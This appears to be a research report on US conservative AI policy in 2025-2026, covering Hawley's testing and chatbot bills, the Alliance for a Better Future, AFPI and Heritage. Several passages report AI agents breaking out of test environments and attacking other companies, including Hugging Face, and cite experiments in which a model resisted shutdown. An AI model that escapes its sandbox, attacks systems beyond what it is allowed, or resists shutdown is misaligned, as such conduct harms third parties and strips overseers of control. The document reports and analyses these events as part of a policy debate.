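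Much of the speech was about workers. Hawley expected self-driving vehicles to put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work, and cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He wanted the law to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, entering into contracts and advising on critical medical treatment, but the testing bill has no such provision. In June 2026 he repeated this message at the Teamsters union's convention in Las Vegas, where he attacked Amazon and other AI giants, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

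Hawley connected job losses to corporate power. He told the conference that every major technology product of the past twenty years had moved power "from us to them", and that AI would entrench the most powerful people in the world. In one sentence of this part of the speech, he called for inspection of frontier systems so that the public could "better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He also wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

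Faster, Please!, a newsletter that champions economic growth, complained that Hawley had portrayed AI as a transhumanist plot by Silicon Valley elites. Hawley was slightly more careful in his speech, saying that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", so his argument does not depend on a conspiracy. But it assumes that the gains from AI go mostly to a small elite, a claim he asserted more than he supported.

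Hawley described the protection of children as the "lodestar" for any guardrails. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI is in "your child's bedroom" and told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's parents allege that the chatbot coached him. The op-ed ends with the fear that a few men will use technology to rule the rest. Despite its title, it does not discuss AI systems escaping human control. Compact magazine, which interviewed Hawley in February 2026, traced his views to a Christian understanding of human dignity, work and the family.

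The bill covered loss of control from the start, but Hawley spoke about it much more in the fall of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He opened an investigation and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack, calling the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At a hearing on September 30, he treated rogue agents as a product safety issue. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him arguing that if an agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who built it recklessly should be responsible. This argument let him discuss the danger without predicting human extinction, and it fit his older complaint that technology companies escape the consequences of what they sell.

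### Chatbots, liability and layoffs

Hawley's other bills deal with narrower harms. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots tell users they are not human, and require age verification for all users. Companies whose chatbots engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or encourage them toward violence would face criminal fines of up to $100,000 per offense, according to K-12 Dive. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. It is far milder than the job protections in Hawley's speech because it would not forbid any of those layoffs.

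After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would amend the main federal anti-hacking law to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. Existing hacking law often requires proof of intent, which is difficult when no human chose the target. Under the bill, developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). "Should have known" is easier to prove than the recklessness Hawley had talked about at the hearing.

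### Objections and replies

The testing act provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted. The department would have to find experts and secure computers within its existing budget, or wait for its own plan to recommend more funding. The same commentary called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into an active one. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The duties it would impose immediately are modest, but the department would have to recommend licensing requirements within a year, so opponents of licensing have reason to worry about where the program leads.

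How long testing delayed a release would depend on how the department ran the program. Without a pass mark, the delay need not be long. But the ban on deployment has no separate starting date, and the program might not exist for 90 days, so companies could be barred from deploying before they could join. A short grace period would fix this.

Access to trade secrets is a more serious problem. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a government collection of weights from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Roll Call (2026) reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, made a similar argument against the GUARD Act's age checks, saying they would create "honeypots" of personal data for criminals. The testing act lets the secretary request only what the program needs, and existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade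 secrets without authorization. These protections do more against careless officials than against hackers. The act sets no security standard for the materials, but its sponsors could add one without weakening the tests.

Republicans most often objected that regulation would help China. The White House was already warning about this when the bill came out, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). At the September 2026 hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed the need to keep up with Beijing. In his op-ed, Hawley argued that the United States could lead in technology while preserving its values, but he did not say how much delay he would accept. The bill addresses the objection more specifically by including tests for ways an adversary could turn an American model into a weapon. However, the Energy Department could fine a company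 in San Francisco far more easily than one in Beijing that posts its model online for Americans to download.

Some supporters thought the bill did too little. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, praised it as a first step in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), but wanted developers to disclose information before they train a model or use it internally. The bill may give the secretary some authority to require this, because it counts a company that is starting a training run as a developer. But its ban on deployment covers only release to outsiders, so it would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began during one of OpenAI's own tests.

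### Progress in Congress

Blumenthal was the only cosponsor when Hawley introduced the testing bill, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no Republican cosponsors. Hawley's GUARD Act drew much more Republican support. Its Republican cosponsors include Katie Britt of Alabama, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Lee of Utah, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), an announcement from Hawley's office. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 in April 2026.

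The subject explains part of the difference, since few senators want to vote against protecting children from sexual chatbots. The committees matter too, because the testing bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee and had not moved by June, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Even the GUARD Act then stalled. Hawley demanded that Majority Leader John Thune bring it to the floor, and Cruz introduced a milder rival with Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz. Cruz's version would restrict chatbots only for children under 13 and would not require age verification, The Daily Signal reported.

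Hawley and Blumenthal tried to revive the testing bill in September 2026, after warnings from AI company employees alarmed Congress. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing before the election. Sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that only a different bill, which Cruz and Thune were drafting with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had a chance before 2027.

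After the Republicans' heavy losses in November, Hawley urged his colleagues to legislate while they still had a majority. His plans by then included a national moratorium on data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that some senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill. That route suited the GUARD Act better than frontier testing. Neither chamber had passed the testing bill by early December. It will expire with the current Congress in January, and Hawley would then have to reintroduce it in a Senate where the Democrats, Blumenthal's party, chair the committees.

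## The Alliance for a Better Future and the social conservative case

Several conservative groups that fought the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 now work together in the Alliance for a Better Future, which went public on March 23, 2026. The Alliance speaks mainly for social conservatives. It supports AI development but wants laws that protect children, families and workers.

### From a group chat to an organization

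The Alliance began as a chat on the messaging app Signal. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn recalls that conservative AI policy hardly existed until recently, and that much of the small circle working on it joined the chat in summer 2025 to stop the moratorium. They stayed in touch after the Senate vote and met in early September to prepare for the next attempt. Their slogan was "no preemption without protection", meaning Congress should override state AI laws only to the extent that it passes strong protections of its own. Until then, they would promote state laws, such as age limits on AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner).

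Littlejohn and others could not run that kind of campaign from a group chat, so they turned to Tim Estes, a conservative AI entrepreneur active in the children's online safety movement. Estes became chairman. The chief executive, Janet Kelly, had been Virginia's secretary of health and human resources under Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican. Littlejohn kept his job at American Compass and chairs the policy council, whose members come from nine organizations. The launch release, Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), lists five of them: the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project.

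The Alliance launched three days after the White House sent Congress its recommendations for light regulation, which many child safety advocates found too weak, according to The Daily Signal. Kelly accused technology companies of spending hundreds of millions of dollars to win "regulatory and legal amnesty". Mike Davis had also used the word "amnesty" against the moratorium. The Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Axios reported in *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* that the money would pay for lobbying in Washington and the states and for advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers. Kelly told Fox News that the country could make great AI "with American values, not just Silicon Valley values" (Macias, 2026, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*).

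Littlejohn rejects the choice between being for or against innovation. He compares good technology policy to the work of the Army Corps of Engineers, which cannot stop a river but can keep it from flooding a town. Applied to AI, this means blocking particular uses, such as sexual chatbots for children, and letting the rest develop. The comparison holds best when officials can tell in advance which uses are harmful. That is fairly easy with such chatbots but much harder with software that might replace some accountants and make others more productive.

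### Unknown donors and a disputed label

The Alliance has not said publicly who funds it. Its launch release names no donor, and neither does Littlejohn's account. congress.wiki's *Alliance for a Better Future* describes it as a Virginia nonprofit with one federal lobbying filing and no reported lobbying spending. The filing covers children's online safety, privacy and intellectual property, and the Alliance has worked with the firm ACG Advocacy. American advocacy nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors publicly. Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, calls the Alliance a "pro-AI" super PAC. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but when a nonprofit gives to one, the public may learn only the nonprofit's name.

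The Alliance's lack of a donor list leaves room for speculation about who funds it. Gage counts the Alliance among the tech right's allies and ties it to Leading the Future, a political network funded largely by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. By contrast, Curtis (2026) alleged in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* that the left was behind much of the right's criticism of AI.

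The "pro-AI" label is a poor guide to a group's policy positions. According to CNBC, Leading the Future and its main rival both accept some guardrails, including protections for children online, and differ most over whether a single federal standard should override state laws. The Alliance's founders came together to stop Congress from blocking state laws and would accept a federal override only if it included strong protections, so they are unlikely allies of Leading the Future.

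Kelly's writing has added to the confusion. In *AI that works for Americans*, published in the Washington Examiner in September 2026, she complained that "doomerism" had convinced many Americans that the technology should be stopped or handed to Washington. She insisted that the United States must win the race with China, and praised Trump's instincts as he prepared an executive order on AI and national security. She asked for children and the elderly to be protected from sexualized chats, suicide coaching and scams, and wanted AI agents "kept on a leash", but she named no bill and did not mention liability or state laws. In its launch video in March, the Alliance had warned of "a sea of grieving families". Its leaders may have softened their tone to keep the White House listening, although they called themselves pro-innovation from the first day.

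### Chatbots and children

The Alliance's strongest argument starts from social media. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina whose son died after an online sextortion scheme, said at the launch that the country had had twenty years to protect children from social media and "dropped the ball". Many conservatives think chatbots could be worse. A chatbot answers each child personally, remembers what the child has confided and is available all night. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to build a chatbot that flatters children and discourages them from leaving. Littlejohn describes such products as designed to "hack the human person for easy profit".

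Much of the evidence comes from parents. The launch video used congressional testimony from families who say chatbots harmed their children or coached them toward suicide, like the parents of Adam Raine, whose story Hawley tells. These cases show that the worst outcomes are possible but not how common they are. In a suicide, it is also difficult to separate the chatbot's influence from the distress that led the child to confide in it.

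America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* cites a more systematic test, published in 2025 by two child safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers opened accounts in children's names on Character.AI, a popular companion service, and talked to its chatbots for 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful exchanges, or about one every four and a half minutes, most commonly sexual grooming. The test is good evidence that the service's protections did not work. But the researchers were looking for harmful exchanges and worked for groups that campaign on the issue, so their rate may be much higher than an ordinary child's. The test also does not establish the "mass dissemination" that the institute describes.

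This weakness matters more for some laws than for others. Hardly anyone defends sexual conversations between chatbots and children, so legislators do not need to know how common they are before forbidding them. A ban on all AI companions for minors would also remove harmless or helpful ones, so the share of children who come to harm matters a great deal in judging it.

Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended chats in late 2025, after lawsuits and bad publicity. Free-market conservatives can cite this as evidence that companies correct their mistakes without new regulation. The Alliance can reply that the company acted only after families sued, which is a good argument for liability.

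The Alliance also commissioned a poll, which found that 77 percent of likely voters preferred a candidate who supports AI innovation with safeguards, especially for minors, to one who says that the United States cannot restrict AI because China would get ahead. Thirteen percent chose the second candidate. Few politicians hold the second position so absolutely, so the question made the choice easy. Eighty-one percent said that AI companies "should have safeguards", which could include voluntary ones, but The Daily Signal reported this as support for "government guardrails". Stronger evidence of support for regulation is that 88 percent agreed that the government should hold companies liable when inaccurate or dangerous information from their AI leads to harm.

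### Friendship and marriage

Social conservatives also worry about chatbots that work as intended. A companion that is always patient and needs nothing in return may be easier to live with than a person. They fear that young people who get used to one will not learn to compromise, forgive or care for others, and so will be less likely to marry or keep friends. Littlejohn writes that AI is depriving the young of the chance to develop "real relationships and true competence".

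The surveys are mixed. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, found in 2025 that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and that about a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Yet 80 percent of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with real friends. The Institute for Family Studies, a member of the Alliance, surveyed adults under 40 in 2024. A quarter believed AI could replace real-life romance, but only 1 percent said they had an AI friend. Chatbot use has grown quickly since then, so the last figure is probably out of date.

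Whether AI companions cause isolation is harder to establish. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed nearly a thousand adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it most were lonelier and socialized less. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Americans had also been marrying less for decades before AI companions became available, so the claim that companions are displacing marriage is a forecast for now. The fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence about sexual content and children.

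### Parents and the state

Conservatives disagree about what parental authority requires. Free-market conservatives say that parents should decide which technology their children use. One family may forbid chatbots, while another might want a tutor for a homeschooled child or a companion that helps a shy teenager practice conversation. On this view, a law that bans AI companions for everyone under 18 takes that decision away from all parents, including those who would have forbidden companions anyway.

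The Alliance replies that parents have already lost control and need the law's help to get it back. It promises in its agenda to put parents "in the driver's seat". Mandi Furniss, a mother who appears in its launch video, said that no parent should have to "fight a machine for the mind of their child". Her family's lawsuit alleges that a Character.AI chatbot told her teenage son, whose parents had limited his screen time, that it could understand why some children kill their parents. If the allegation is accurate, the chatbot worked against the parental supervision that free-market conservatives rely on.

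A child can open a free account on a school laptop or a friend's phone, and a conversation leaves few traces a parent would notice. Even careful parents can do little if the company does not tell them the account exists. But this reasoning supports parental controls and consent requirements better than it supports a ban. A rule requiring a parent's permission would give the decision to the family, and both sides could defend it on conservative grounds.

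### Age checks

To apply any rule for minors, a company must check everyone's age. Adults may have to show identification or let software estimate their age from their face before asking a chatbot about a drinking problem or a crisis of faith, and some will decide not to ask. Cato and NetChoice have objected to such checks on privacy and free speech grounds. The Alliance lobbies on privacy as well as child safety, and Kelly wants financial information "kept private", so the objection ought to trouble its own members too.

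Supporters of age checks answer that shops have long checked the age of people who buy alcohol or pornography. An outside service can also confirm that a user is over 18 without telling the chatbot company who the user is. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, since the service still has to see the user's document and users must trust it to delete the document afterward.

The Supreme Court strengthened part of the conservative case in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages. But that law covers material that states may lawfully keep from children, and most of what chatbots write is not in that category. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have free speech rights of their own. An age limit on sexual chatbots would therefore probably survive a challenge,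 but one on all AI companions would be at much greater risk. Some courts may also decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, which would make the broader laws easier to defend.

### Jobs and the dignity of work

The Alliance's second major concern is work. It complains that companies ask workers and creators "to train their own replacements" while passing the costs of their ambitions on to communities. In an interview with The American Conservative, Littlejohn compared uncontrolled AI development to a runaway train. Many skeptics think the country has been through something similar before. It lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010, after politicians of both parties had promised that trade would make the country richer and that workers would find other jobs.

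The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the places most exposed to Chinese imports. They found that many stayed poorer for over a decade and that fewer young people there married. This matters to social conservatives because it links economic loss to a decline in marriage. The lasting losses are also the best reason to take the comparison with AI seriously, since they contradict the assumption that labor markets adjust quickly.

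The evidence that AI is already doing something similar is weaker. The America First Policy Institute cites a 2025 study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that unchecked AI could cause "large-scale job displacement". The study found that employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady among older workers in the same occupations. Overall employment kept growing. The study therefore points to a serious problem for people starting their careers, but not yet to large-scale displacement. Factory closures did the most harm to middle-aged workers in particular towns, whereas jobs exposed to AI are spread across the country, so the damage may take a different form even if it grows.

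The dignity of work is a separate argument, because it would apply even if AI made everyone richer. Kelly calls work "the backbone of families and communities". On this view, a job gives people duties, habits and the respect of others, and a monthly check from the government would replace only the wages. Research on layoffs offers some support. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that long-serving men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s died at higher rates for many years afterward. But those men also lost much of their income, so the study does not show how much of the harm came from losing the work itself.

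The Alliance has said much less about remedies. Its agenda would "incentivize innovation that augments human labor" but does not name the incentive. Kelly wants "a hard commitment" that AI will create work instead of erasing it. Nobody could enforce such a commitment from technology companies unless Congress wrote it into law, which would mean telling employers whom they may replace. Hawley is one of the few Republicans who have proposed that.

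### Catholic and evangelical teaching

Many of these arguments have religious roots. In his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, Pope Leo XIV warned of the dangers of AI and of technology more generally. In 2025, he said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that he saw AI as another such revolution, with new challenges for human dignity and labor. Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical, *Rerum novarum*, defended private property but also asked governments to protect workers from exploitation. It also insisted that the state must not absorb parents' authority. Conservatives on both sides of the argument about chatbots can therefore find support in the same tradition.

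The Catholic principle of subsidiarity offers a way to decide between them. It holds that the smallest body capable of handling a problem should do so, and that larger bodies should help when smaller ones cannot. Littlejohn, a Protestant, includes subsidiarity alongside federalism in the Alliance's agenda. The principle favors families over states and states over Washington. It also permits a law when parents cannot deal with a powerful company alone, but it does not settle whether they can.

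The Vatican addressed chatbots more specifically in *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two of its offices published in January 2025. The note condemned passing off AI as a person and called for careful oversight where AI deceives people in education, relationships or sexuality. A law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines would fit that teaching closely.

Evangelical bodies have taken similar moral positions but asked less of governments. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI. Its signers held that machines must not replace sexual intimacy between husband and wife, that a person's worth does not depend on economic output, and that governments must never hand their authority to AI. In 2023 the convention resolved that leaders in government and industry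 should regulate and use the technology with great care, but it did not recommend any particular law. Two prominent evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in a 2025 letter to Trump. They welcomed fast progress on useful tools but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

These texts give religious conservatives a reason to care about AI that does not depend on polls or employment figures. They are less helpful to someone drafting a bill, because a Southern Baptist could accept every principle in the 2019 statement and still think that churches and parents should put them into practice without help from Congress.

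### Results by December 2026

The Alliance opposes federal preemption of state AI rules. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December, when a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate debated the question, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Democrats, governors and many other groups also opposed preemption, so the Alliance can claim only part of the credit for the absence of such a law.

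Some legislators, including Obernolte and Trahan, now accept the trade described in the Alliance's slogan. But the federal duties in their June draft mostly concern catastrophic risks, whereas the Alliance wanted protections for families, workers and communities. Even on catastrophic risks, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

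The Alliance has had less success with its own proposals. Hawley's GUARD Act, the federal bill closest to its aims for children, won unanimous approval in committee and then stalled. States have continued to pass AI laws, but it is hard to tell how much the Alliance contributed because several of its members were already lobbying state legislatures before it existed.

According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the Alliance spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three Republicans lost their Senate races. The spending totaled about $2 million, a fifth of the smallest budget the Alliance had announced for the year. Collins was a natural choice because she had joined the effort to strike the moratorium, but Hinson had voted for the House bill that contained it.

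The Alliance also bought an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who lost too. It promoted AI and warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate the technology "for their benefit". The advertisement gave no indication that its sponsor also wanted regulation.

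## The America First Policy Institute and the Heritage Foundation

The Alliance for a Better Future tries to influence politicians through advertisements and lobbying. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) and the Heritage Foundation, two much larger organizations, depend more on access to officials. AFPI has published a long list of AI safeguards it wants in federal law. Heritage also wants to protect children from AI, but in its main 2026 paper on AI it endorses no bill and warns against hasty regulation.

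### AFPI's ties to the administration

Veterans of Trump's first term founded AFPI in 2021 to keep his ideas alive while he was out of office. Two of them, Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon, joined his cabinet in 2025 as secretaries of agriculture and education. Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025) described AFPI as a "shadow White House policy shop" that would also train future officials. Chad Wolf, an AFPI executive and former acting secretary of homeland security, called its work an "outside support system" for a movement now in government.

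AFPI's record on other subjects shows what this access can achieve. The Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*, a Washington Post story from November 2025, reported that Trump's administration quickly put into effect the immigration, trade and tax policies AFPI had developed between his two terms.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) came to AI fairly late. Its October 2025 news release, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, named Chris Stewart, a former Utah congressman, as the team's chair. The team's policy director, Yusuf Mahmood, had clerked for Senator Todd Young of Indiana. Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House science office, joined as a fellow. The campaign director had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and for Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee.

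In November the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced a three-year, $10 million program called "Winning the AI Race". That is about $3.3 million a year, a third of what the Alliance said it would spend in 2026. The announcement names no donors. Stewart told the Post that the program would make the economic transition "easier" for workers, but he had few specific ideas about how.

In an agenda that month, the America First Policy Institute rejected both "onerous regulations" and "blind optimism", and compared heavy AI regulation to the environmental rules that, in its view, ruined the American nuclear industry. On jobs, it asked for better statistics, more apprenticeships and voluntary guidance on the reliability of AI agents. It also promised to protect workers from replacement by "incompetent, unreliable AI", a promise that does not cover workers replaced by competent AI.

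### Which state laws AFPI would keep

Six days after Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, AFPI published advice on how to carry it out, titled *An America First Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood and Burtell, 2025). Mahmood and Burtell praised the order but wanted the administration to aim its lawsuits and funding conditions at "only the most egregious state excesses". They defended transparency and child safety laws in Utah and Arkansas and rejected Colorado's law as a "woke" mandate that forces companies to build diversity, equity and inclusion into their systems.

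Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. It covered unequal effects on protected groups as well as unequal treatment. Mahmood and Burtell object to the rule on effects, known as disparate impact, because a developer might adjust accurate outputs to make the results for different groups more equal. This could happen, and many conservatives oppose disparate impact rules in any industry. But the law did not prescribe a model's political views, so Mahmood and Burtell's claim that it compels "anti-American ideologies" goes well beyond the text.

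Mahmood and Burtell distinguish laws that dictate what a company's model should output from laws that require the company to inform the public. They say the order targets the first kind, quoting its phrase about laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". But the order also targets state laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures, and a company could use that clause to challenge the transparency laws AFPI wants to save. Mahmood and Burtell do not discuss the clause, though they defend only transparency rules that do not compel speech.

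The federal law they recommend would require chatbot providers and app stores to verify users' ages. It would forbid chatbots from discussing sex, suicide or self-harm with minors, and ban AI-generated sexual images of children. Companies would also have to detect dangerous conversations with minors and report them to parents and "appropriate authorities". This would intrude on privacy more than age checks, because companies would have to monitor conversations.

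Under the December paper's proposals, AI companies would have to publish the value judgments they build into their models, serious security incidents, and their own tests for abilities that might endanger national security. They would also have to disclose any payment for how a model presents candidates or ballot measures. The November agenda had proposed to "require or incentivize" most of these disclosures, while the December paper would require them. Mahmood and Burtell also asked Congress to establish CAISI in statute and give it a budget, but CAISI's security guidance would remain voluntary.

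### National security and frontier models

AFPI wrote little about frontier models in its first papers. By spring 2026, these models were good enough at hacking that some companies withheld their best ones from the public. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) called new releases "national security events" and asked the government to assign agencies to test frontier AI independently. He did not say whether companies would have to cooperate.

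His reasoning depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mahmood estimated that they catch up with the frontier in about three months on average, and argued that neither the developer nor the government can limit their spread after release. Defenders therefore have little time to prepare once a dangerous ability appears. This argument is in tension with AFPI's own agenda, in which the institute attacked the Biden administration's treatment of open-weight AI and wanted to give open-source developers more computing power. AFPI could reconcile the two by supporting restrictions on only the most dangerous open models, but it has not proposed a rule for identifying them.

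### "Human Flourishing in the Age of AI"

AFPI published its longest statement on AI, *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (Thayer, 2026), in August. Drawing on Aristotle, the American founders and Pope Leo XIV, Joel Thayer argues that people flourish through family, church, neighborhood and nation. He says that government secures their liberty by keeping order, and that companies cannot take over this job because they answer to shareholders. As evidence, he notes that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. He also cites Palisade Research experiments in which an OpenAI model resisted being shut down, and concludes that AI executives "can't even control the monster they created".

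Thayer's evidence is uneven. He warns that a politically biased AI could expose its opponents' private details, cut off their bank accounts and publish their passwords. He then writes, without giving a source, that Anthropic's Mythos model "did exactly this to financial institutions".

Thayer's proposals for children are clearer. Besides age verification, he wants parents to have continuing access to what their children discuss with AI companions and to be able to limit, pause or end their use. AFPI's approach leaves more to the family than Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban such companions for minors. Thayer dismisses the complaint that this would infantilize teenagers as "not serious". He does not address the harder case of a child who asks a chatbot for help because a parent is violent.

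Thayer would also restrict AI software and hardware from hostile countries. The possible measures he lists include labels showing where an AI application comes from, tariffs on countries that hack American infrastructure, and forced sales of adversaries' investments. He is particularly worried about Microsoft, which hosts a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its cloud service. Thayer reports Microsoft's statement that it controls the servers and the data, but he still thinks such partnerships disqualify the industry from directing AI's future.

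The paper's most surprising demand is for "non-discrimination provisions" that would stop AI companies from favoring some political, religious or moral views. Thayer suggests that one way to do this is to make companies enforce their own terms of service impartially. That narrow version resembles consumer protection. A broader version would have officials judge whether a model's answers are balanced, a power that a future Democratic administration would inherit. Mahmood and Burtell had praised transparency because it does not require companies to adopt particular values.

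### The statement of September 15

On September 11, 2026, the America First Policy Institute published a report on a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. The report found that between April and August, experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their companies' test environments and attacked at least ten other companies.

Four days later, while Congress was debating new safety legislation, AFPI issued a statement from Michael Faulkender, who by then chaired its AI work. Faulkender called for the United States to protect its lead in AI and to address "legitimate national-security risks through existing authorities". Using powers the government already has would not require a new law such as Hawley's testing bill.

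Those powers are substantial but poorly suited to testing. Prosecutors can use anti-hacking law, the Commerce Department can control exports, and agencies can set conditions when they buy AI, but none of these powers clearly lets the government require companies to submit models for testing before release. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models had also disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

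On August 27, a federal court limited another existing power when it set aside the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic's contract with the department barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and it made the designation when Anthropic refused. AFPI had filed a brief supporting the government in April, and it criticized the ruling on August 28.

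### What Heritage recommends

Heritage published *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards, 2026) as Backgrounder 3966 on June 23, 2026. The paper is meant to describe the policy landscape before anyone proposes laws. Bret Swanson directs the Heritage center the paper is named after, and Jay Richards is a vice president for social and domestic policy. They feel an "urgent temptation to propose something—anything" but advise other conservatives to resist it, because governments have often regulated technology badly and AI changes almost daily.

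Swanson and Richards sort opinion on AI along several spectrums and seek a middle position on each. They want policymakers to take the coming transformation seriously while avoiding hype, which they call "prudent inflationism". On safety, they place effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement prominent in funding AI safety work, at one extreme and accelerationists at the other. They describe effective altruists as "secular doomers" who want aggressive intervention and even a global authority that includes China. They fault accelerationists for dismissing concerns about privacy and pornography. They recommend "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" but do not say what these would be or who would enforce them.

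Swanson and Richards are firmer about what they oppose. They argue that a pause in AI development would help China, that conflicting state laws would "grind America's competitive edge to a halt", and that many state proposals are "panicked overreactions". A year earlier, Heritage had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, partly because it offered no federal safeguards in exchange, but Swanson and Richards do not propose any specific safeguards either.

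They also write that safety worries "nearly ground AI to a halt" under Biden, but ChatGPT came out during his presidency, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each then released several more powerful models before he left office.

Swanson and Richards are most willing to see government act on behalf of children. They want to give parents more power and promote "age-appropriate limits", while letting schools use AI tutors that do not replace reading, writing and arithmetic. They admit that conservatives failed to prepare for the harm globalization did to some communities, and say conservatives should do better with AI's effects on work. They think a future in which the government pays people not to work would probably be dystopian. But they expect some jobs to disappear, and think some of them should, which separates them from Hawley.

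Heritage and AFPI disagree about Anthropic. Swanson and Richards wrote that the Defense Department had tried to renegotiate a signed contract and could instead have declined to work with the company again. The two groups also disagree about how to fight political bias. Thayer would use non-discrimination rules, while Swanson and Richards hope that competition among many AI models will prevent what they call a "woke AI monopoly".

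### Staff, drafts and the president's words

A think tank can influence a government by supplying its officials. Pam Bondi, whom Axios listed among AFPI's alumni, was attorney general when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force against state AI laws, which put her in charge of the lawsuits that AFPI wanted to keep narrow. Most of AFPI's other cabinet connections were less useful, because the agriculture and education departments do not run AI policy. The Post reported that White House staff with deep ties to the technology industry, including David Sacks, had largely developed that policy.

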